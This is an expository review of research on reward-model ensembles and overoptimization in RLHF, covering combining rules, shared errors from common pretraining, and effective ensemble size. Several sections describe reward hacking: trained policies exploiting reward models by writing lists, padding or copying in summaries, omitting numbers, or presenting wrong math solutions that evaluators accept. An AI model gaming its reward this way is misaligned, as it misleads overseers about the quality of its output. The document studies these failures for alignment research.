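The 75% gain in gold score corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. One possible explanation is that the ensemble helps most on a minority of prompts where a single model picks a very bad response, which raises the average score a lot but the win rate only a little.

In the table, most of the gain under best-of-n comes from averaging five models, and the best cautious rule adds another 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the rules differ little and that the mean does well. Caution matters more under PPO, where the cautious rules beat a single 7-million-parameter model 58 to 59% of the time, while the mean of five such models barely beats one. The standard deviations in the PPO rows are around 3 points, so gaps smaller than that mean little.

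The absence of overoptimization at 8.4 nats on clean labels is weaker evidence for a combining rule than it looks, because single models come close to the same result. When Coste and colleagues reproduced the curves of Gao and colleagues, they used noisy labels because overoptimization was hard to observe at the values of n they could feasibly run.

### Reinforcement learning

The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Their distance from the initial policy is the average of half the squared log probability ratio, because the plain average of the log ratio fluctuates and can come out negative. The two measures agree when the policy has changed little, but the squared version gives much bigger numbers when the changes are large. For example, a log ratio of 10 counts as 50. The distances in the PPO plots, which run to 150, therefore can't be compared with the 8.4 nats of best-of-n.

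Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reached higher gold scores than the alternatives, but those scores still eventually fell. A KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented this with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the same stability required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended with a clearly lower gold score. The mean was in between, and with noisy labels it did best at a coefficient of 0.1.

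In practice, the ensemble helped by allowing a weaker KL penalty, but it did not replace the penalty. However, the researchers picked each method's coefficient by its final gold score, and a developer without a gold model would need human evaluations to make the same choice. The cautious rules matched or beat the average single model at every coefficient tried, and their advantage was largest at small coefficients. A strong penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward models have seen, where there is less to exploit.

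The experiments also measured how much the members disagreed during training. When the policy optimized the mean, the variance across members nearly tripled from a low starting point with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold from a much higher one with noisy labels. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, it grew by about 20% with noisy labels. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving toward responses that some members scored much higher than others, as the argument for caution predicts. The smaller growth under the variance rule does not prove that the disputed responses were bad, since penalizing variance would lower it in any case, but the gold scores moved in the expected direction.

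In a longer, 10,000-step run with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembling removes the need to stop training early, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. With a fixed KL coefficient, the training objective has a best policy at a finite distance from the initial one, so longer training mostly tests whether the policy stays near that optimum. The runs without a KL penalty, in which policies trained with the cautious rules overoptimized, are better evidence of what happens under stronger optimization.

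In sample responses, the ensembles removed repetition but did not prevent factual errors. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model named the right airport and then repeated, in slightly different words, that it is a major hub for domestic and international flights. The policies trained against the cautious rules did not repeat themselves, but one put the airport 43 miles away and another 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy will often get such facts wrong, and a 44-million-parameter reward model is poorly equipped to detect the errors, whatever its random seed.

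### Penalty strength, ensemble size, model size and data

The remaining experiments varied one setting at a time and compared the gold scores at the end of optimization. The main PPO results averaged three training seeds, but most of the PPO comparisons here used only one because the researchers saw little variation between seeds.

Four members did noticeably better than three, and in most cases five did about as well as four. Coste and colleagues expect diminishing returns from adding more, as would happen if the members' errors overlap. The variance rule tolerated different values of λ across ensemble sizes, so λ needed little tuning in this setup.

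Larger reward models helped every method, and ensembles kept an advantage at each size. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward models are the most informative case because they are almost as large as the policy. The cautious rules still outperformed single models at this size, but the policy learned more slowly, and the difference became clear only after the researchers doubled the PPO run to 6,000 steps. Overoptimization may not show up in a short run because the policy has not moved far enough. With 44-million-parameter reward models, more training comparisons also helped every method, and ensembles added a further gain at each data size. Ensembles also kept their advantage when the researchers raised the share of reversed labels to 35%.

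Among the five individual models, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. A developer who trains a single reward model therefore can't tell from its loss on held-out comparisons whether it will be overoptimized. An ensemble helps partly by reducing the risk of relying on one bad seed, and this benefit doesn't require using some members' scores to detect errors in others'.

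### Later tests in the same kind of setup

Coste and colleagues listed two open questions, whether the results would hold with larger models and other datasets, and whether ensembles would still help when developers collect new preferences during training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) partly answers the first. It used OPT, a different family of open models, with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary PPO overoptimized over 15 epochs, and an ensemble of three reward models reduced the overoptimization. The reward model was no larger than the biggest one in the earlier study, so this extends the result to another model family but not to a larger scale.

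*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) addresses the second question. Robert Kirk also worked on the earlier study, and the team reused its 7-billion-parameter gold model, its AlpacaFarm data and the small Pythia checkpoint from which its reward models were trained. The policy had 410 million parameters. The team repeated the whole process four times. In each round, the current policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the team trained a new reward model on the labels. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

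Their ensembles consisted of the reward models from successive rounds, so the members were trained on different data. Averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone. Wolf and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier study, which they read as showing only limited gains from averaging. That reading fits the PPO result for the smallest reward models in the table above, but fits the best-of-n rows poorly. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds and training one reward model on them worked best.

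A likely reason is that each member had only 1,000 comparisons, half of what reward models needed to do clearly better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Each member may therefore have been close to useless by itself, whereas the pooled model had up to 4,000 comparisons. The threshold comes from different models and may not carry over exactly. When Wolf and colleagues started from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model instead of the 70-million one, both the mean and the minimum improved a great deal and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. This fits the idea that an ensemble needs members that are reasonably good individually.

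Wolf and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value that was enough for the cautious rules in the earlier study, which makes their test harsher. In the first round, the gold score turned negative at distances above about 200. It stayed positive at such distances in later rounds, but every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round. Collecting fresh preferences did more to control overoptimization than any way of combining the old reward models.

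*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a less favorable result. It used AlpacaFarm prompts with an 8-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3 and reward models based on the much smaller TinyLlama. PPO with the minimum began to overoptimize early, as did ordinary PPO. The paper attributes this to the small dataset of 20,000 comparisons, which made the reward models less accurate than in its main experiments. Its authors also had less reason to tune the minimum carefully, because they were proposing a rival method. But the result agrees with the unpenalized runs of Coste and colleagues, where the minimum delayed overoptimization without preventing it.

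### Random label errors and systematic ones

All of these experiments depend on simulated labels, and the kind of error in the labels affects how much an ensemble can help. Researchers still reverse labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did. For example, *PORT* (2026), which proposes a new way of training on preferences, reversed 30% of its AlpacaFarm labels to imitate noisy annotators.

Randomly reversing labels caps the difference between two scores without changing their order. With 25% of labels reversed, an ideal reward model scores the better response log 3 (about 1.1) higher, however much better it is. Aouad and colleagues prove a related result for noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. When they pick the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, the expected gap in quality between it and the best available response shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons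 grows.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that, up to a point, reversing labels at random didn't affect a reward model's accuracy. Yet in the best-of-n experiments above, noise clearly made single reward models easier to exploit. The two findings are compatible if held-out accuracy is a poor guide to exploitability, as the five validation losses suggested. With a limited dataset, each network fits some of the wrong labels, and how it fits them depends on its seed. The higher initial disagreement among members trained on noisy labels supports this explanation. Averaging removes much of this seed-dependent error. It can't remove errors that come from the dataset, since all five members trained on the same reversed labels, but random reversals have no common direction for a policy to exploit.

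Human errors often follow a pattern. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. If labelers make random mistakes 25% of the time, the longer response wins half the comparisons, so the labels don't favor length. Now suppose labelers always choose the longer response when it is better, but also choose it in half of the pairs where it is worse. The labels are still wrong 25% of the time, but the longer response wins 75% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to reward length, and more data will only reinforce this. Five ensemble members trained with different seeds will all learn the same bias.

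The arithmetic for this case is in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, which splits each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, independent of each other. With J members, the variance of the averaged error and the expected disagreement are

Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

E(disagreement) = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

With five members and a total error variance of 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 if all of the error is individual. If all of it is shared, the disagreement is 0, and the minimum and the variance rule give the same score as the mean. Random label noise makes more of the error individual, which is the kind an ensemble handles best.

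*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings and corrupted the ratings in two ways. Random corruption lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known better answers, from 80.4% with a quarter of the ratings corrupted to 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all. A "systematic shift", which represents miscalibrated raters whose ratings are off by a similar amount throughout, had almost no effect. This shift does not favor one kind of answer over another, so the result gives no reason to expect the same robustness to labelers who like length, confidence or flattery.

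This gap is harder to see because Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the preferences and to score the policies. If the gold model gives longer responses higher scores, length counts as true quality, and a policy that learns to write longer responses gets a higher final score. To test systematic errors in this setup, they would have had to bias the labels toward one trait and score the policies without that bias, which they did not do. They also did not ask people to rate the policies' responses, so a 75% gain in gold score is not an estimate of how much more people would like them.

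## Why reward models built on the same pretrained model share mistakes

Coste and colleagues started every ensemble member from the same pretrained network. Gleave and Irving had earlier trained ensembles in much the same way on real human comparisons in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They found that disagreement among the members gave little indication of where the ensemble was wrong.

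### Disagreement that barely tracked error

Gleave and Irving wanted to train reward models with fewer human labels. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so it would help to ask people only about the pairs that would improve a reward model most. An ensemble might identify those pairs, since its members should disagree where the existing data doesn't determine the answer.

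They started from small versions of Gopher, DeepMind's family of language models, mainly one with 417 million parameters. They gave each member its own randomly initialized output layer and trained the whole network on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. For each member, they also flipped a coin for every comparison and either doubled its weight or dropped it, so each member trained on a different random half of the data, on average.

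In the labeling experiment, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, revealed the human label for one of them, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried four ways of choosing the one:

- at random;
- the comparison where the prediction was closest to 50–50;
- the comparison where the members' predicted probabilities varied most;
- the comparison that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

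Over five training seeds, no method did significantly better than random choice.

That result alone doesn't show that the ensemble is at fault, because the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested ensembles against known answers. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, drew labels from them, and trained ensembles on a subset. They then checked whether the members disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble's prediction was further from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. With 42 members, disagreement therefore accounted for about 13% of the variation in error rank. Giving the members different halves of the data made no significant difference.

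The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so when it predicted 70%, labelers agreed about 70% of the time. The two findings are compatible because calibration covers all the uncertainty in a prediction, including the part that comes from people splitting on close calls. Disagreement among members is supposed to isolate the part that comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could remove, and here it mostly failed to do so.

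Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. A reward model can learn from a few thousand labels only because it stays close to a pretrained network that already represents language well. If Gleave and Irving were right, staying close also makes the members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, and guessed from the trend in their results that ensembles of thousands of members might also work. But they did not train an ensemble of separately pretrained members, so their explanation remained a conjecture. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that the shared starting model confounds the result, but that he was not confident it was the only cause.

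### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on other data. Because held-out performance doesn't distinguish them, something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

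One of their experiments varied the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed separately. They took five copies of BERT, a language model from Google, that differed only in the pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests designed to defeat shortcuts, such as treating two sentences as equivalent because they share many words, and this variation depended on both seeds. The ratio of the variance between the five pretraining groups to the variance inside each group ranged from about 5 to 25 across the stress tests. It would be around 1 if the pretraining seed had no effect. Accuracy on the standard test predicted stress-test performance poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.07 for the shared-words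 test.

For a reward model, the unfamiliar data is whatever an optimized policy writes. Changing only the fine-tuning seed produces some variety in scores on this data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), even ten output layers on one frozen 2-billion-parameter network gave conflicting scores on benchmark pairs. For an ensemble to be useful, its members must disagree about the responses that a policy would exploit.

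### Separately pretrained reward models

In a 2024 paper at the Conference on Language Modeling, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the comparison that Gleave and Irving had not. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size used the same text corpus, architecture and training objective, but different random seeds. The seed determined the initial weights and which part of the corpus the model saw, since no run got through all of it.

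They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they formed two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. Members of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different pretraining run.

There were three tasks:

- **Summarizing Reddit posts**, with the human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues.
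- **Helpful dialogue**, with human comparisons of an assistant's replies. They used half of the 44,000 examples for the reward models and half for the policy.
- **Factual news summaries**, with reward models trained on labels for whether one text supports another, rather than on comparisons.

The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 for the two summarization tasks and a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family for dialogue. Each policy was optimized by best-of-n, with n up to 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue, and by reinforcement learning with a range of KL coefficients.

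Two automatic judges evaluated the results. One was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The team therefore also prompted a large PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 compared each optimized response with one from the initial policy eight times in each order, and the majority decided the result. Because this was expensive, the team used PaLM 2 only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

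### Same-base models overrate each other's choices

The 25 reward models for each task had similar accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation across models 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (0.6 points).

The differences appeared under optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries and then had the others score its choice. With 3-billion-parameter models, the average scores for the chosen summary were:

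- 2.88 from the reward model that chose it;
- 2.63 from models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model;
- 2.35 from models with a different pretraining run.

Compared with separately pretrained models, the reward model used for selection overrated its top-scoring response by 0.53, and reward models with the same base repeated about half of that error. For 220-million-parameter models, the error was 0.28, and models with the same base repeated nearly three quarters of it. The true errors may be larger, since separately pretrained models can also share errors.

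The gap between reward models that share a pretrained model and those pretrained separately did not close at larger model sizes. On Reddit summaries, the gap was 0.21 at 220 million parameters, 0.40 at 770 million and 0.28 at 3 billion. On dialogue, it narrowed from 0.23 to 0.13, so the persistence that Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize is clearer for summaries.

Reward models built on the same pretrained model also agree more often on which summary is best. When two 3-billion-parameter reward models scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they didn't. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

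The reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and pairs built on different pretrained models agreed less than pairs that shared one.

Shared mistakes affect how far a developer can trust one reward model to check another. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure the result. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated how much the policy exploited the one it was trained on.

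### How much the ensembles gained

The table gives best-of-n win rates with the mean as the combining rule, according to the fine-tuned judge. A win means that the judge scored the selected response above one from the initial policy. (In the experiments of Coste and colleagues the opponent was a single reward model's choice, so the two sets of win rates are not comparable.)

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
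|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On Reddit summaries, separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble at each size. Five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs came within 0.3 points of a single 3-billion-parameter model. On dialogue, the finetune ensemble achieved much of the gain, and the PaLM 2 judge's ratings did not differ significantly between the types of ensemble. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries, and they were significantly lower for single models than for ensembles on both tasks.

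Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n and produced outright overoptimization. These are the fine-tuned judge's scores for Reddit summaries, again with the mean. A smaller KL coefficient lets the policy move further.

| Reward model size | KL coefficient | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
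| | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 220-million-parameter reward models, every policy got worse when the KL coefficient dropped from 0.03 to 0.01, though the pretrain ensemble's policy declined least. With 770 million parameters, only the policy trained against the pretrain ensemble kept improving. With 3 billion, all three policies improved, and the two ensembles performed about equally well. But the same coefficient can produce different KL distances. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted quality against KL distance, pretrain ensembles consistently did better.

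The results in the 3-billion-parameter rows are also too favorable. Those runs showed more overoptimization under the PaLM 2 judge than under the fine-tuned judge, with win rates falling as the policies moved away from their starting point. The fine-tuned judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably misses some of their mistakes.

Ensembles were only slightly better than single models on factual summaries, and pretraining their members separately added almost nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model for this task led to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

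### The mean against the cautious rules

The researchers also compared combining rules. In best-of-n the differences were small, and the mean was usually at or near the top. For 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensembles, the win rates were:

| Task | Mean | Mean − s | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

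They judged taking the minimum of the members' scores inferior overall. With the smallest models on Reddit summaries, though, the conservative methods did slightly better than the mean. A pretrain ensemble won 73.1% of comparisons with the mean minus one standard deviation, 72.7% with the minimum and 72.1% with the mean. They suggest that variance between ensemble members is a bigger problem at that size.

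On dialogue, the rule for combining scores mattered more than the type of ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, a finetune ensemble that used the mean won 80.5% of comparisons, more than a pretrain ensemble with any of the other three rules. A developer could pay for five pretraining runs and lose the benefit by combining the scores too cautiously. Taking the minimum discards four of the five scores for every response, which wastes information when the members are all reasonably good and differ mainly by noise.

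This is weaker evidence against caution than it seems. Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules helped most in reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning results of Eisenstein and colleagues cover only the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Those three scored similarly for pretrain ensembles. On dialogue, with 3-billion-parameter models and the weakest KL penalty, the fine-tuned judge's scores were 2.65 for the mean, 2.69 for the mean minus one standard deviation and 2.61 for the median, compared with 2.25 for a single model.

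### Five exploits that survived

Better scores from a judge don't show that the exploitation has stopped. Eisenstein and colleagues searched the trained policies' responses for habits that were rare in both the initial policy and the preference data, and measured five of them during reinforcement learning. They compared a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble with policies trained on each member separately, using 770-million-parameter reward models.

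In the dialogue task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists. The share was about the same among preferred and rejected replies, so the labels did not favor lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses were lists. This happened with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble.

On Reddit summaries, reinforcement learning with the ensemble doubled both the average length and the longest passage each summary copied from the post. Here the preference data does contain a hint of the problem, since the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more. Reinforcement learning amplified these tendencies until the summaries were far longer than was typical of either group.

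In the factual news summarization task, the summaries became shorter and the share of numbers in them dropped quickly. A summary that omits numbers of people, sums of money and years contains fewer claims that could be false. This happened with all five reward models and with the ensemble.

These experiments used only the mean. Taking the minimum might have limited the list habit if the two members whose policies wrote fewer lists did score lists lower. But a policy can also write few lists because it found another way to score well first, even if its reward model would have rewarded lists. For the other four exploits, the five members behaved so alike that any rule for combining their scores would have had little disagreement to use.

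### What a reward model keeps from its pretrained model

Pretraining is one source of these shared errors. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared image classifiers that started from the same pretrained weights with classifiers trained from scratch. The classifiers that shared pretrained weights made similar mistakes, had similar internal features and ended up close together in parameter space, within one basin (a connected region of parameter settings where the training loss is low). The classifiers trained from scratch made different mistakes and ended up in different basins.

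According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), a pretrained language model may favor a few basins rather than one, and models in the same basin tend to handle unfamiliar data in the same way. Fine-tuning with different seeds can therefore produce different strategies, but only a few. This would fit the results above, in which finetune ensembles helped, but less than pretrain ensembles.

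In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined these inherited tendencies in ten leading open reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the open language models of Meta and Google. They scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and independence higher, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

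The published reward models had different training data, so the team also trained its own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. When the team varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together on these words. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

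They traced the difference back to the language models themselves with a formula that reverses the usual use of the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty takes a starting model and a reward and produces a new model. Given two existing models π₁ and π₂, one can instead ask which reward would have turned π₁ into π₂:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

Here c(x) is an arbitrary constant for each prompt and β sets the scale. The raw log ratio is erratic for words that neither model would use, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability the two models give each word. They paired every Gemma 2 model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with every Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

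Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their pretraining seed, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of changing only the seed. They do show that a reward model's scores can come from its pretrained model rather than from the preference comparisons used to finetune it, at sizes well beyond the 3 billion parameters that Eisenstein and colleagues reached. Every member of a finetune ensemble would inherit such a bias, because all of them start from the same pretrained model. The evidence is limited to one-word answers and a few dimensions of value, and the typical difference was medium-sized.

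### Extrapolating alike, far from the data

Pretrain ensembles also rewarded lists and long summaries, even though their members were pretrained from different seeds and so didn't inherit these mistakes from one base model. The members still shared a corpus, an architecture and a set of human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues add that, regardless of seed, ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it for cases unlike the training data.

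*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) calls a model distance-aware if its stated uncertainty reflects how far an input lies from its training data. Ordinary deep networks are not guaranteed to have this property. Their confidence depends on how far an input is from the decision boundary, so they give confident answers to inputs that are far from both the training data and the boundary.

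A made-up example shows what this does to an ensemble. Suppose five reward models have all learned that longer summaries tend to win, and that they add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 to the score for each extra sentence. In the training data the summaries differ by a sentence or two, and the members' small differences are harmless. Now a policy writes a summary with x extra sentences. The combined bonus is

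- 0.10·x under the mean;
- 0.08·x under the minimum;
- about 0.086·x under the mean minus one standard deviation.

All three grow without limit. But the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives 0.1·x − 0.0001·x², which peaks at 500 extra sentences and then falls.

The members' disagreement about which summary people would choose even shrinks as the summary gets longer. The five models predicted an 83% to 92% chance that people would prefer the longer summary when it had 20 extra sentences, and a 99.2% to 99.9% chance when it had 60. Measuring uncertainty by the spread of predicted probabilities, as Gleave and Irving did, would therefore assign the least uncertainty to the most absurd summary.

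Real networks are nonlinear, and separately pretrained ones may depart from linearity in different places. But every ensemble member has to extend a trend learned on ordinary responses to responses that nobody compared, and the training data doesn't show where that trend ends. Eisenstein and colleagues expect other uncertainty methods that are not distance-aware to fail in the same way, and recommend techniques that explicitly represent how far a response is from the labeled data.

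### Why the simulated experiments looked better

Eisenstein and colleagues describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. Both teams found that ensembles beat single reward models, and both saw quality decline when the policy moved far enough from its starting point. They differ on how much an ensemble of reward models built on the same pretrained model protects against mistakes before that point.

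The labels are the most likely reason. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, while human comparisons contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. When a policy exaggerates such a tendency, a judge that wasn't trained on those comparisons can rate its output as worse.

The training procedure differed as well. Coste and colleagues recorded the distance and the gold score at points along each run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy in the middle of training may not be the best one available at its distance, so they trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient. These policies had more time to learn to produce outputs that the reward models overrated. Neither team repeated the other's design with its own models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the longer training.

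Newer evaluators still have this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on grade-school math problems with the combined verdicts of several language models as its reward. Its accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found ways to present wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

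## How shared errors limit what an ensemble can do

How much error is left after averaging depends on how far the members' errors overlap, and a short calculation gives the amount.

### The effective number of members

Suppose an ensemble has J members that score responses on a common scale. A member's error on a response is its score minus the response's true quality. Let every member's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Taking the mean divides the total by J²:

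Var(mean error) = (1/J²) · (J·σ² + J(J − 1)·ρσ²) = σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

With independent errors this is σ²/J, and with identical errors it is σ², the same as for one model. For cases in between, we can ask how many independent members would give the same variance. The answer is the effective number of members:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
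| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As J grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, an ensemble of five reward models has nearly the same effective number as an ensemble of a hundred. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for interviews with people who resemble one another, such as neighbors. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same ceiling for committees that vote. It also shows that in a standard model of correlated votes, any positive correlation leaves majority voting with some error that adding voters can't remove.

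Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Their panel of ten judges consisted of five open models, each with two prompt styles. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also compared two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

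A high effective number also doesn't rule out a group of members that fail together on one kind of response, because ρ is an average over all pairs of members. To imitate such a failure, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on comparisons where judges with a strong bias toward one position already supported the rejected response. When they raised the share of reversed labels from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of verdicts backed by at least three quarters of the judges fell from 90% to 79%. Yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The correlation fell because the affected comparisons split the panel, with most judges wrong and the rest right.

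### What disagreement leaves out

If each member's error is again split into a shared part and an independent individual part, ρ is the share of the error variance that is shared. The expected disagreement is then

E(disagreement) = σ² · (1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J

If each member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation, the variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement among members (the variance of their scores around the ensemble mean) add up to σ². With five members and σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.36 for the mean error and 0.64 for the disagreement, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.84 and 0.16. As the members' errors become more correlated, the ensemble becomes less accurate but appears more certain. A developer who knew σ² could subtract the disagreement from it to estimate the variance of the mean error, but measuring σ² requires knowing the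 true quality of the responses.

The formula for disagreement also assumes that the members have the same zero point on each prompt, since differing offsets add to the disagreement.

No cleverer analysis of the scores can recover the shared part, as Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Fix a prompt and write member j's score for response a as

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

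where q is true quality, b_j is the member's constant offset on this prompt, and the errors e_j average zero over the candidate responses. Now take any function h(a) that also averages zero over those responses. The same scores can be written as

r_j(a) = [q(a) + h(a)] + b_j + [e_j(a) − h(a)]

If true quality were q + h instead of q, and every member's error were lower by h, every score would be the same, and so would anything a developer could calculate from the scores, including the disagreement between members. But the ensemble's mean error would be lower by h, so a developer can't determine it from the scores.

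For example, suppose half of the candidates are long, and let h be 0.5 for long answers and −0.5 for short ones. If the members score long answers one point higher on average, long answers may be one point better, or every member may overrate them by one point. Distinguishing these cases requires either information from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check, or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

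*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale (2026)*, a study of ensembles that predict a robot's movements, describes a similar limit. It distinguishes between random noise, uncertainty about a model's parameters, and inadequacy of the model itself. The spread across members can reflect uncertainty about the parameters, but not an inadequacy that all members share.

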